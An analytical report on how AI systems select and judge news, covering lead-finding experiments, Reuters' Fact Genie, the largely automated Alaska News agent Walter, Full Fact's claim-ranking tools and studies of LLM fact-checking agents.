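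Comparing a model with the average of several people's ratings makes the test even easier to pass, because averages cluster near the middle of the scale. Software that gave every lead a 3 would be useless as a filter, but if three people rated at random, it would still be within one point of their average 84 per cent of the time.

The ratings from o3 and o4-mini had correlations of .52 and .46 with the researchers' average, so both models tended to rank the better leads higher. But all five models had larger squared errors than if they had given every lead the researchers' overall average. They tended to rate too generously, which a newsroom could partly correct by raising its threshold.

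The percentages also leave out missed leads, which the models never rated. If each missed lead counts as a disagreement, o4-mini drops from 92 to 80 per cent and falls behind o3, at 83 per cent.

The three researchers also disagreed with one another. Agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No model could therefore have matched all three closely. It would be useful to know how often each researcher's score came within one point of the average of the other two, because a model that did as well as the researchers might be good enough for a first sift.

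### A week of live alerts

The researchers then used o3 on live news for a week. Once a day, the system collected articles that Google Alerts had found with keywords such as "AI" and "journalism". It extracted 274 leads, about 39 a day, from 89 articles. Each daily run cost about 15 cents. One of the researchers, a reporter on this beat, assessed a random sample of 20 leads.

The software's average rating was 3.27 and the reporter's was 3.47, but they often disagreed about individual leads. Their ratings were the same in 26.7 per cent of cases and within one point in 46.7 per cent, which fits 4 and 7 leads out of 15. Random ratings would give about 3 and 8. This is poor evidence that the software was better than chance, though 15 leads are too few to show that it wasn't. Each gave a 4 or 5 to half of the leads that the other rated that highly.

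Even so, three leads in the sample were new to the reporter and rated highly by both. That is a good return for 15 cents a day, even if the reporter has to read many weak leads to find them.

Hagar and colleagues describe several recurring errors, which seem to have different causes. The software overrated vague ideas, such as "AI-driven investigative tools", when the reporter wanted a concrete case and someone to call. This may have been due more to the prompt than to the model, because none of the prompt's four news values mentioned specific detail, and it gave double weight to appeal to a general audience, which a reporter on a specialist beat may not need. The software also undervalued practical impact compared with technical innovation. That error was probably due more to the model, since the prompt explicitly included impact.

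Four of the 20 leads were duplicates because the software read each article separately, without checking whether it had already found the same project elsewhere. An engineer could probably fix this by having it compare new leads with old ones. Predicting whether a project would surprise people on the beat is harder, because that depends on years of earlier coverage and on unpublished conversations.

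### The stories nobody sees

An editor can overrule the software only on stories it shows, and the live test did not measure how many the software missed. The reporter's sample came from the 274 leads that o3 had extracted, so it excluded any leads that o3 had overlooked or that were in articles Google Alerts had failed to find. The recall of one half refers only to how the software rated leads it had already found.

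Attempts to improve a filter can also make it miss more stories. Reporters complain about the junk they see, so engineers make the filter stricter, and it then rejects more good stories along with the junk. Reporters don't complain about the lost stories because they don't know about them.

A newsroom can estimate how much it is missing by reading a random sample of what the filter rejects. Suppose a filter receives 2,000 items in a day and shows a reporter 50, of which she thinks 25 are worth pursuing. She then reads 200 of the 1,950 rejected items and finds two more good ones. If 1 per cent of all the rejected items are good, the filter missed about 20 stories, and its recall was

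25 / (25 + 19.5) = 56 per cent

Because the estimate rests on only two stories, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 missed stories to about 70, so the filter's recall could be anywhere from 26 to 91 per cent. If she did this for 20 days and kept finding good stories at the same rate, the recall range would narrow to roughly 48 to 64 per cent. She could get a more precise estimate for the same effort by reading more of the items that only just failed, as long as she adjusted for this when estimating the total.

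Ideally, she would not know which items the filter had rejected, since she might judge them more harshly. A colleague could mix them into her usual list. A second reader would also help, given how much Hagar's raters disagreed. The newsroom should run the same check on a reporter skimming without software, because people overlook good stories too.

Whose stories a filter misses may matter more than how many it misses. In *Exploring the News Judgment of Large Language Models*, Long, McCray and colleagues (2025) told several LLMs that they worked in a local newsroom and asked them which missing-persons cases to pass on to reporters. They varied the victims' race and gender at random and ran each combination of city, cases and instructions 50 times. All else being equal, most of the models were more likely to select cases in which the missing person was Black, whereas critics have long accused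 the press of paying most attention to missing white women. This tendency was much weaker when only the victims' names hinted at their race. It also changed with the instructions, which told some models to treat people equally and others to promote social justice.

An editor might defend such a preference as a correction for past neglect, but should choose it deliberately. A reporter who saw only the recommended cases would struggle to notice the preference, because the evidence comes from comparing them with the cases left out.

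### Six seconds at Reuters

Reuters uses a filter of this kind on a much larger scale. Its Fact Genie tool reads company press releases and suggests headlines, which journalists check before publishing. Chris Peters, who edits the agency's fast news alerts, told colleagues that the tool scans a whole document in under five seconds and that the first alert often goes out within six (Gupta, 2025, *From lab to newsroom*). At a conference in London in March 2026, editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni said Fact Genie had also begun to write some "urgents", the first few paragraphs of a breaking story. She said a person makes sure they are correct before Reuters sends them out (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing 'red line'*).

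In six seconds, a journalist may be able to check a profit figure in a headline against the release, but hardly has time to read the rest of the release and judge whether another fact is more important. The journalist can still do that after sending the first alert, by which time clients have already seen what Fact Genie put first.

An earlier stage, which gets less attention, determines which releases the LLM reads. In the conversation that Gupta reports, product manager Sri Prasad said that Reuters handles 100,000 releases a day and first uses AI to remove those that are not newsworthy. This also helped make the tool faster, because the LLM had less to read. Reuters publishes about 100,000 business alerts a month, so even if each came from a different release, only about one release in 30 would produce an alert. Most of the rejected releases are surely dull, but the human check that Galloni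 described applies to what Fact Genie writes, so it cannot catch a release that the filter wrongly removed.

Newsworthiness also depends on the customer. *How Reuters is using artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) quotes the media scholars Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi, who point out that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank's decision could cost traders a lot of money. A filter built for traders might reasonably reject the closure of a small factory that will not move a share price. A newspaper in the factory's town would need a different filter, even if the traders' filter worked perfectly.

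Galloni said the tools are very good at routine work but have trouble prioritising and "don't have news judgment". She has seen far more of Fact Genie's output than any outside researcher, but she gave no error rate and didn't say which mistakes better instructions would fix.

Some of the mistakes seem fixable. Ramachandran, in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists*, says that when Fact Genie got a news judgement wrong, journalists could explain exactly why and what it had missed. Ramachandran is Reuters' chief technology officer and has an interest in presenting the tool well, but if he is right, journalists can turn at least some of these explanations into instructions. Peters said that in a team of 100, at least 10 to 15 people might be writing their own prompts. So some of the Reuters journalists who use the tool also help set its standard, which should make it easier to correct.

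Junior journalists gained the most speed from Fact Genie, while the most senior ones could already match it on some tasks. In another Thomson Reuters project, senior editors took longer with AI-written synopses because they reread the originals and examined what the AI had chosen. This kind of checking could reveal an omission, though a manager might see the extra time as a failure of the tool.

### PA's red line

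PA Media, the British news agency, has a stricter rule than Reuters about writing with AI. Its editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, said on the same panel as Galloni that PA would never use AI to generate newswire copy. Asked whether PA would let AI skim a series of press releases and write a summary, he said no. Galloni replied that Reuters does. However, Reuters does not generate pictures or video with AI, and it requires a person to approve Fact Genie's text, unlike Alaska News, where an AI agent publishes by itself.

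The two agencies are closer on using AI to find news. Lefley was happy for AI to search huge datasets so that PA could get important information to the public faster. PA's rule guarantees that a journalist writes the story, but software may still have selected which records the journalist read. A rule about who writes the copy therefore only partly keeps public-interest judgements in human hands.

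The difference may come from what each agency sells. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Ebrahimi, 2026) compared public documents from Reuters, the BBC and *The Guardian*, and concluded that each organisation's use of AI reflected its funding, values and mission. PA was not in the study, but it fits this pattern. Lefley described its product as a reliable first account from reporters in places such as courtrooms and Parliament, whereas many of Reuters' clients pay for speed.

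### Do stronger models have better news judgement?

The models in the trade-press experiment are more than a year old, and later research suggests that some of its weaknesses may be temporary.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of people's taste can be put into words. The journalism data included which press releases news outlets covered and which articles editors put on the homepage. The researchers trained one model on the texts and the recorded choices. A second model used scores on written criteria, which algorithms had found by looking for patterns in the choices. In journalism, the written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of what the first model could predict.

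The 85 per cent is the share of the first model's advantage over guessing that the criteria captured, not how often they made the right choice. That advantage is based on how often a model ranks a chosen text above one that editors passed over, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. If the first model did so 80 per cent of the time, capturing 85 per cent of its advantage would give 75.5 per cent. The models were also predicting what editors and readers had chosen, including choices shaped by habit, rather than what they should have chosen.

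Still, the result suggests that a prompt can capture much of news judgement, and that four general news values were a crude attempt at it. The missing part seems to involve novelty and surprise. The written criteria worked badly on, for example, a BBC article about people who cannot form mental images. Spangher and colleagues also found, across several fields, that a small gap in the criteria can matter more when the candidates are closely matched, which is when an editor would most want help.

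Hagar (2026, in *FieldGuide*) has since tested a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on 38 documents that the Chicago police had released under public-records requests. The model suggested five leads with access to all the files, five with a topic map that guided it to parts of them, and five with a search tool that returned selected passages. A journalist, a regular news reader and Hagar rated the leads without knowing which method had produced each one. Newsworthiness averaged 3.40 out of 5 with all the files, 2.80 with the map and 2.13 with the search tool.

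The raters agreed only weakly, and with five leads per condition, the order could easily change in another test. There were also no leads from human reporters for comparison, so the ratings can't show whether GPT-5.5 has better news judgement than o3 or a person. But the model did best when nothing had narrowed its reading beforehand. In that condition, it used about two and a half times as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost) to find leads as it did with the map. It also made the most serious factual error in the test, treating part of an ammunition purchase as the whole.

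Software can also search directly for novelty. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a *New York Times* system that combines an LLM with signals of what is new to help reporters find leads in documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The paper cites the resulting journalism, which is good evidence that the system finds useful material but doesn't show how much it misses.

Hagar proposes that such software track which documents it has opened, point out the areas it has not visited, and reserve part of its budget for unusual records. A reporter could then pick a few unopened files to read herself.

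## Alaska News: an AI agent that selects, writes and publishes

Alaska News, a local news site launched in Anchorage in 2026, publishes many of its stories before anyone has read them, whereas at Reuters a journalist approves Fact Genie's output before it is published. The site's main AI agent, Walter, is named after the newsreader Walter Cronkite. It goes through council agendas, recordings of public meetings, official filings and notices, picks out what looks like news, and writes the stories.

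On 21 September 2026, the home page of Alaska News listed about 4,700 articles, some by a second agent, Melinda. Marketplace, a US radio programme, reported an output of about 20 items a day, including stories about Juneau's summer sales tax and a man ticketed for killing a moose out of season.

Five people built and run the site. The twin brothers Lee and Lucas Brown, who earlier founded the technology company Tune, developed the original software. The others are Cale Green, who used to work for the political news site Alaska Landmine; Matt Larkin, a pollster; and Grant Robinson, who has worked as a communications aide to the governor. *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska* (Schlosser, 2026) describes the brothers' new venture as replacing the traditional newsroom with AI. According to *Alaska News*, a review by the news-rating website Media Bias Fact Check, the founders describe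 a more modest aim of expanding coverage of meetings, records and communities that other outlets cover less.

### What the agent looks for

Nat Herz, executive editor of the weekly *Anchorage Press*, interviewed Walter for the newspaper. Chua quotes the agent's answer about how it finds stories, which listed votes and other decisions, deadlines, spending, changes in the law, safety instructions, conflict, named people and the communities affected. The agent said humans also point it to tips, documents or angles.

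This answer is not evidence of how the software works. An LLM can produce a sensible list of news values whether or not anyone built that list into it, and this one would fit in most journalism textbooks. The founders support part of the answer when they say that AI monitors public records and identifies stories, but their account doesn't show whether the list is in Walter's instructions or only in its answer. The published stories don't settle this either, because almost any local news would fit the list.

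Even if the list is accurate, it has no weights or threshold. On 20 September, Melinda wrote up an award of $110,693 from the Indian Health Service to a subsidiary of Koniag, an Alaska Native corporation, for a medical coder at a health centre in Kansas. The story involves spending and a named organisation, but few Alaskans seem to have needed to know about it. An editor with room for ten stories would probably have dropped it.

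### Which stories a person reads first

Accounts differ on whether a human checks every story before publication. CommsTrader's *Twin tech founders who left Seattle for Alaska*, which appears to be a rewrite of Schlosser's article, names Green as the human editor and says he fact-checks Walter's output before it is published. But in KYUK's *This Alaska journalist interviewed an AI 'news reporter'*, Herz says the AI posts some stories without any human intervention, and Chua writes that the site publishes most stories automatically.

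The site's AI policy, as Media Bias Fact Check reports it, explains most of the difference. Software reviews every AI draft before publication, and editors hold back some stories to read first. Editors eventually edit or review nearly all the articles, but mostly after publication, so CommsTrader's claim is true only of the stories they hold back.

When an editor has fully reviewed an article, the page names that editor, though the name alone doesn't show whether the review came before publication. Media Bias Fact Check does not say which kinds of story the editors hold back. This matters because a wrong name in an arrest report does much more harm than a wrong date for a committee meeting.

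One person could manage to read 20 stories a day, which would take five hours at 15 minutes each. Checking them against their sources could take far longer, because a single council meeting may last three hours. Editing a story after publication is too late to keep a mistake from its first readers, although the editors are still accountable under the policy.

The headline of the top story on 21 September said that troopers had arrested a man on a "drug warrant" after a traffic stop in Nikiski, but the story's web address contained the words "meth warrant", probably from an earlier headline. This small difference can matter because, although the troopers found methamphetamine on the man during the stop, according to the story's summary, the warrant was not necessarily for that drug. Either an editor or the automated review may have changed the wording.

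### Asking a program about its owners

To interview Walter, Herz had to go to Green's office and type his questions on Green's computer. When he asked whether the owners had hidden political motives, Walter replied that it could not speak for their motivations. It referred some other matters to the human team.

Herz had good reason to ask, because people close to Mike Dunleavy, Alaska's Republican governor, help to run a site that reports on state government. Herz describes Larkin as a conservative pollster who has been a confidant of Dunleavy, and Robinson has worked for the governor. Chua describes one of the founders as the governor's current spokesman.

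Herz thought the refusal was reasonably fair, because he would have given a similar answer about his bosses when he was a reporter at the *Anchorage Daily News*. The comparison is generous to Walter, because a reporter may notice that an editor keeps cutting stories about the governor, and can complain or resign. Walter's answers depend on its training and instructions, and its owners control the instructions. A reply that the owners had no political motives would have been just as uninformative.

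The site's coverage is better evidence. Media Bias Fact Check found no consistent left or right slant. One article it examined compared the fundraising of Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, and Dan Sullivan, the Republican incumbent, without favouring either. But published articles cannot show whether the system passed over a record that would have embarrassed the governor.

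Outsiders could investigate this because Walter works mainly from public records. They could list a month's audits, contracts and board decisions from state departments and from city governments, then compare the share of each list that became stories. A lower rate for the state would show which omissions to examine, but it would not prove political bias, since the state's records might be duller.

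### Publishing a record and asking for an explanation

On 20 September, Walter reported that Juneau was moving forward with a $27 million federal buyout of 16 flood-prone homes on View Drive. The city's Assembly had not decided whether homeowners or the city would pay the 25 per cent local share. If the share applies to the full amount, it comes to $6.75 million, or about $420,000 per home. This was a good choice of story because the sum was large and residents could still try to influence the decision.

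A reporter might then ask Assembly members how they planned to vote, and why. CommsTrader quotes Walter as saying that it does not make phone calls or interview people. The founders also say that the human editors handle contact with sources.

A story about a murder charge in the village of Emmonak shows the problem with relying on records alone. According to Media Bias Fact Check, the story came entirely from an Alaska State Troopers dispatch. It disclosed this, said the defendant was presumed innocent, and noted that the available record contained no response from him or his attorney. These disclosures are useful, but a police dispatch is unlikely to include the defendant's side, and readers could easily mistake the missing response for a refusal to comment. *The Times*, by contrast, printed Flood's denial when it named him.

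A third story began with reporting by people. On 28 October, *The New York Times* reported that Democrats had secretly recruited candidates to split the Republican vote in Alaska's Senate race, including a man with the same name as Senator Dan Sullivan. Alaska News' *Times reports Democrats worked to recruit Alaska's second Dan Sullivan* (2026) relayed the claims the same day. Its summary attributed them to the *Times* and reported denials by Peltola's aides and the national Democrats. The byline was "Alaska News", not Walter, so a person may have written the story.

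Anyone could see two Dan Sullivans on the ballot, but finding out why took much more work. In KYUK's *How the New York Times broke the story on secret candidate recruiting* (2026), the *Times* reporter Kellen Browning describes flying to Petersburg, the fishing village where the second Sullivan lives, and pressing him about whether anyone had pushed him into the race, which Sullivan denied. Browning also persuaded Peltola's former campaign manager to speak on the record. The campaign had fired her in August and she had been preparing to sue it, so he looked for corroboration elsewhere.

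Software could have detected the matching names and flagged them for someone to investigate, which would have contributed to a watchdog judgement. But Alaska News mostly makes candidates' filings easier to read. That is a different service from finding out who arranged them, though it can help. Herz, for instance, who says AI saves him a lot of time, could use Walter's stories as tips.

Some of this gap comes from how the founders designed the system. An agent could email Assembly members with questions, and current models could write good ones. Persuading a reluctant source to risk speaking on the record would be harder to automate.

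### Compared with no coverage

Chua makes the strongest case for the site. She argues that the alternative to its stories is no coverage at all. If no reporter was going to cover a meeting, it matters less that a reporter could have covered it better. As precedents, she cites Narrative Science, whose software wrote up Little League baseball games, and Automated Insights, whose software let the Associated Press publish hundreds more stories about company earnings than its staff could write.

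In cases like these, someone can decide beforehand to cover every game or every company on a list, and the software can work from a table of results. Walter has to find the news in a long meeting, so it can get the facts right and still miss the most important decision. Even so, Chua's argument works well for a village council that no reporter attends, though not for the Sullivan story, which would not exist without human reporting.

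An owner's decisions can also cause the lack of coverage. In 2024, Juneau Empire's *Juneau radio station KINY is using AI to generate news stories* reported that apparently AI-written articles had increased on the station's website around the time it dismissed its two full-time news employees. One article, about Father's Day, could have been about almost any town. The *Empire*, a rival, had hired one of the dismissed journalists and relied partly on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes. Its report also did not show that AI had caused the dismissals. But an owner who can fill a website cheaply with AI-written articles has less reason to keep paying reporters.

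Alaska News was a new site, so it had no newsroom to replace. But it could still reduce human reporting if it takes subscribers from outlets that employ reporters.

Herz complained that the site had far more stories than any healthy reader would want to sort through. Chua accepts that this is a burden, but expects it to become a problem of distribution, with AI agents gathering stories for individual readers. Those agents would have to judge what matters to each person. The site already makes similar choices. On 21 September it put the Nikiski arrest above the $27 million buyout in Juneau, perhaps only because the arrest story was about an hour newer, which doesn't make it more important.

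Mistakes also weaken the argument that the site's coverage is better than none. If 1 per cent of its 4,700 articles contained a serious error, that would be 47 articles. Residents might accept that in return for learning about thousands of public decisions, but someone the site wrongly named as a murder suspect would have been better off with no coverage.

Media Bias Fact Check listed no failed fact checks for Alaska News when it updated its review on 9 October 2026. This is weak evidence about the true error rate, because fact-checkers rarely investigate stories about subjects such as contracts for medical coders. Alaska News has a corrections page and keeps revision histories, but neither helps with an error that nobody notices. Stories with few readers are the least likely to attract complaints, and these are the stories that Chua's argument supports. The editors could get a better estimate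 by checking a random sample of articles against their sources every month, and they could publish the results.

### Who can change what counts as news

The site's publisher, Communities News LLC, says it has no outside investors or parent company and gets its revenue from subscriptions. Advertisers therefore have no influence over the site, but the five people who run it set its standard with few outside checks. Readers have some influence because half of each subscription becomes credits they can direct to the authors they read, though these credits may reward popularity more than public interest.

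Newspaper owners have always been able to influence coverage. But an owner who wanted gentler treatment of a governor would usually have needed editors and reporters to cooperate, and some of them might have objected or told a rival paper. The owner of an automated site might need to change only a sentence in the agent's instructions. Readers would have trouble noticing the change because they would not know which stories the old instructions would have produced.

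Written instructions can also make an owner's influence easier to inspect. The site could publish them with a dated record of every change, the reason for it and who approved it. Few newspapers could document their owners' wishes in as much detail. Outsiders could compare the instructions with Walter's stories and the records it passed over, although publishing the instructions would not show that Walter followed them.

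Alaska News is the first newsroom on the Communities News platform. If others join, their editors could write their own instructions for the agents or inherit the standard that five people chose for Alaska.

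## Choosing and judging claims in automated fact-checking

Walter's stories rely on public records, in which an official's claim may be wrong. Fact-checkers examine such claims, but also have far more material than they can read. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reports that its software analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts during the 2024 UK election campaign. The charity reached about 217 verdicts, or roughly one for every 660 items. It had to choose which claims to check before it could judge any of them.

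### Five steps from speech to verdict

Suppose a health minister says on the radio, "We have halved waiting times at Northfield Hospital, and next year we'll halve them again." An automated fact-check of this claim would have five steps, each involving some value judgement.

1. Detect the claims. Software transcribes the interview and picks out the parts that someone could check. Its designers must decide whether the promise about next year counts.
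2. Decide whether they are worth checking. Time spent on the minister is time not spent on a rumour about a vaccine.
3. Retrieve evidence. The system searches for hospital statistics. The average wait may have fallen while the number of people waiting more than a year rose, so someone must decide which figure is the fair test.
4. Reach a verdict. If waits fell by 46 per cent, the system needs a rule about whether "halved" is acceptable.
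5. Explain the verdict. The explanation could begin with the large fall or with the exaggeration, and many readers won't get past the first sentence.

The second step is the most obvious public-interest judgement, and researchers have designed it in two quite different ways.

### Should software score importance?

ClaimBuster, which researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built in the mid-2010s, combined the first two steps. People labelled sentences from US presidential debates as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or factual and worth checking. The third label was for claims whose truth the general public would want to know. A model trained on these labels scored each new sentence from 0 to 1 for check-worthiness, meaning how much a claim deserves a fact-checker's time.

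That definition comes close to treating the public interest as whatever interests the public, which the British press code rejects. People may be curious whether a candidate met a film star, and bored by a misleading claim about pension accounting that will cost them money. Importance also changes over time. A claim about Soviet missiles could be urgent in one debate and of only historical interest a few decades later.

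In *Toward Automated Factchecking* (2021), which came out of a collaboration with Full Fact, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues asked annotators to classify sentences by the type of statement they made, and left fact-checkers to judge their importance. They used seven labels: personal experience, a quantity in the past or present, correlation or causation, current laws or rules, a prediction, another type of claim, and no claim at all. They wanted labels that different annotators would apply consistently across topics and over time. People can agree that "Unemployment fell by 2 per cent" is a claim about a quantity and still reasonably disagree about whether it deserves a fact-check.

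Such disagreement causes trouble for a system like ClaimBuster. If half the annotators consider a sentence very important and half consider it trivial, a model trained on all their ratings may give it a middling score that none of them would defend. This is a realistic worry, because the three researchers in the trade-press experiment hardly agreed about newsworthiness.

But labelling claims by type still leaves fact-checkers with a lot to read. Full Fact says its labels reduce hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands. If 30,000 were left, one person spending five seconds on each would need about 42 hours. At that scale, someone has to rank the claims or read only a fraction of them.

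Labelling by type isn't completely neutral either. Full Fact's software removes predictions because nobody can verify them yet. But a politician who says a rival's tax plan will cost every family £2,000 is relying on a calculation that a fact-checker could examine today. If software drops every sentence about the future, politicians can avoid scrutiny by using the future tense.

### Full Fact's tools and the harm score

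Full Fact's software now scores the importance of claims as well as detecting them. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) explains that the software monitors newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media and the record of Parliament, and processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday. It labels each claim by type, topic and speaker, and scores how likely the claim is to be worth a fact-checker's time. The highest-scoring claims appear under topic headings each morning.

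The tool therefore falls between the two older designs. The software ranks the claims, as ClaimBuster did, but fact-checkers decide which to investigate and can search everything else. How much that freedom matters depends on whether they have time to look beyond the morning list.

A newer feature ranks claims by potential harm, based on how wrong a claim is, how believable it sounds, and how likely it is to make people act. Organisations can choose whether to turn it on, according to *The UK's fact-checkers are sending their AI to help Americans cover elections* (Nyariki, 2025). *AI and the Future of News 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Full Fact and the Spanish fact-checker Maldita had built a generative AI component around this kind of ranking.

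The underlying model comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, who studied 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact checking what matters*, sets out three questions to ask in turn:

- Would the claim, if people believed it, give them a substantively false understanding?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm?
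- Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it?

How many people must act on a claim to cause harm depends on the kind of harm. Thousands of Americans believed that a paedophile ring was operating from a Washington pizza restaurant, but one believer was enough to attack it. A boycott needs thousands of participants to damage a large company.

The model counts physical harm, violence, distorted public policy and economic damage, but gives very little weight to false beliefs that have no further effect. This standard is sensible for an organisation trying to prevent poisonings or riots, but less suited to watchdog work. A fact-checker could think a minister should explain an exaggeration about a hospital even if it might not lead anyone to act.

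Many fact-checkers seem to consider more than harm when choosing claims. In a survey reported in *Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack*, 81 per cent said they considered whether a claim came from someone influential, and 54 per cent said they considered whether it could cause future harm. These figures don't show how much weight fact-checkers give each factor, but a list ranked only by harm would probably place some influential people's claims lower than these fact-checkers would.

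Unlike most measures of newsworthiness, the harm score makes predictions that researchers could compare with events. Cunliffe-Jones lists this comparison as work still to do, and says that getting different people and organisations to apply the model consistently is a challenge. Testing the model will also be awkward because a fact-check may prevent the predicted harm, which would make a correct warning look like a false alarm.

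The choice of standard will matter more if many organisations share it. Maldita.es' *Prebunking at Scale* (2025) describes a project by Full Fact, Maldita and the European Fact-Checking Standards Network to build a common AI tool and method, drawing on the experience of more than 40 organisations. A small fact-checker could gain monitoring that it could not afford alone, but it would also tend to miss the claims that any shared harm score overlooked.

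### Giving an LLM a fact-checker's methods

Full Fact uses AI to find claims but says it never asks a model whether a claim is true. Researchers have been more willing to let models judge claims. In October 2026, Chen, He and Li tested whether LLM agents would reach better verdicts if they could consult the methods of professional fact-checkers (*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*).

Chen and his co-authors started with two public documents from the news agency AFP, its fact-checking stylebook and its description of how its fact-checkers work. They used an LLM to help turn these into a "skill", a set of written instructions that an agent can consult while it works. The skill has ten reference files on subjects such as breaking up a complicated claim, judging sources, verifying quotations and checking numbers. At each step the agent chooses the files it needs. They left out AFP's editorial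 policies, so the agent received only AFP's methods for checking a claim.

They added the skill to DEFAME, an existing system that searches for evidence, reads it and gives a verdict. The main test used 491 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that real fact-checking organisations had examined. For each claim, the system had to search a set of documents that mixed useful evidence with many distractions. It then chose one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence. A second test used 199 more recent claims and the open web. These are the percentages of correct labels:

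| Model | AVeriTeC, no skill | AVeriTeC, with skill | Open web, no skill | Open web, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.4 | 74.2 | 39.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9 | 76.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9 | 69.1 | 56.4 | 62.9 |

The skill helped every model, though Qwen's gain on AVeriTeC was not statistically significant. Giving the agents AFP's original documents added only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit came from rewriting general guidance as specific procedures. Most of the gain came through better searching, since GPT-4o gained three of the four points when it used the skill only to look for evidence.

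With the skill, GPT-4o still got about 124 of the 491 claims wrong, and it did much worse on the open web, where a working fact-checker would use it. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which might do considerably better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

GPT-4o's performance was also less even across the four labels than its accuracy suggests. The researchers averaged its F1 scores for each label, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones, and the result was only 50.2 per cent. The difficulty probably lies with claims for which the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, where an editor would most want a second opinion. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) report in *Althea* that the system of that name had an F1 of 0.23 for these claims on AVeriTeC, compared with 0.80 for refuted claims and 0.68 for supported ones.

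Nor does either result show that software can choose claims well. Professional fact-checkers had already decided that everything in AVeriTeC was worth checking.

### Is 53.52 per cent close enough to 52?

One of the claims, from a 2020 speech by President Muhammadu Buhari, was that 52 per cent of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. The agent without the skill found an estimate of 53.52 per cent for 2022, treated this and other international data as close enough, and labelled the claim "supported", which matched the benchmark's answer. The agent with the skill looked for direct evidence about 2020, found none apart from the speech, and answered "not enough evidence", which the benchmark marked wrong.

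Chen and colleagues call the second answer reasonable but perhaps too conservative. Choosing between the two is hard without knowing why someone is citing the figure.

The numbers differ by 1.52 percentage points. If the urban share rose by 0.76 points a year, the 2020 figure was exactly 52. But suppose, to be strict, that the true 2020 figure was 53.52. Whether the claim was close enough would then depend on the argument it was used in. The arguments below are invented.

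| The speaker's argument | Effect of the gap |
|---|---|
| Most Nigerians now live in towns and cities | None, because both figures are above 50 per cent |
| The urban share has grown by one point since last year | Serious, because the gap is larger than the growth |
| The cities need a water budget based on 52 per cent of the population | The plan would leave out about 3 million people in a country of 200 million |
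| A fund for countries that are at least 53 per cent urban should reject Nigeria | Decisive, because the correct figure reverses the conclusion |

When an argument depends on a threshold, an error in the claimed figure leaves the conclusion intact if that figure and the best estimate are on the same side of the threshold. If the claimed figure is 52 and the best estimate is 53.52, the conclusion holds for a threshold of 50 but not for one of 53. No fixed margin, such as two percentage points, would give the right answer in both cases.

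Cunliffe-Jones makes a similar distinction in his model. He calls a claim "narrowly inaccurate" if the error does not change what people essentially understand. His example is a report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane but gets the cause and the number of deaths right. This judgement also depends on the argument, because the type of plane would matter a great deal if the report were about whether that type was safe to fly.

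A system can't apply such a test if it receives only the sentence about Nigeria, but it might be able to if it receives the whole speech, since current LLMs are good at working out what a passage is arguing. The fact-checking organisation still has to decide whether to label a slightly wrong figure "supported" whenever the conclusion holds, or to insist on accuracy because other people will repeat the number in other arguments. It should apply the same rule to the president and his critics.

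Another question of standards is whether missing evidence refutes a claim or leaves it unresolved. One claim was that the judge Amy Coney Barrett had made a remark about "stupid questions" at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing. The agent without the skill accepted it because Barrett had shown that her notepad was blank. The agent with the skill did not treat the blank notepad as proof of the remark, found no source for the wording, and correctly labelled the claim "refuted". In the Nigerian case, the agent with the same skill had responded to missing evidence with the label "not enough evidence".

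The difference may be justified. Many people recorded the hearing, so a remark that appears in no transcript was probably never made, whereas a missing population table proves very little. But someone has to decide how thoroughly a system must search before it treats missing evidence as a reason to doubt a claim. A mistake could lead to a false accusation that someone invented a quotation.

### Does AI help people judge later claims?

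Readers who see how a fact-checker reached a verdict might judge the next claim better themselves. Churina and colleagues tested this with 961 adults in the United States, who judged claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

The researchers randomly assigned 640 people to three groups. The Summary group (218 people) received Althea's verdict and the evidence for it. The Exploratory group (203) chose how to examine the evidence with Althea, such as by looking into the source or comparing opposing arguments, and gave provisional judgements along the way. The Random News group (219) read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited 321 more people for a Self-search group, who checked claims with the websites and tools they would normally use.

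About ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea. The first three groups judged five claims they had seen before and five new ones, and the Self-search group judged only new ones. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

| Group | Straight after the task | Repeated claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random News | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |
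| Summary | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Exploratory | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Self-search | 73.2 | not tested | 77.1 |

Althea helped people a lot while they were using it, and ten days later they still did eight or nine points better on the repeated claims than people who had read unrelated news. On new claims, they did no better than that group. Guiding people through the evidence worked no better than giving them a verdict. One session with Althea doesn't seem to have made people worse at judging claims, but it did not teach them a method they could use alone.

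The Self-search group's 77.1 per cent is striking but much harder to interpret. The researchers recruited this group separately, and only 45.8 per cent of its members returned, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups. Perhaps people who were good at the task were more willing to return. If those who dropped out would have averaged about 48 per cent, the whole group would have done no better than the Random News participants who returned. Churina and colleagues say that the advantage remains after their worst-case adjustment for dropouts. The group had also practised without Althea, so the second test was closer to what its members had done before.

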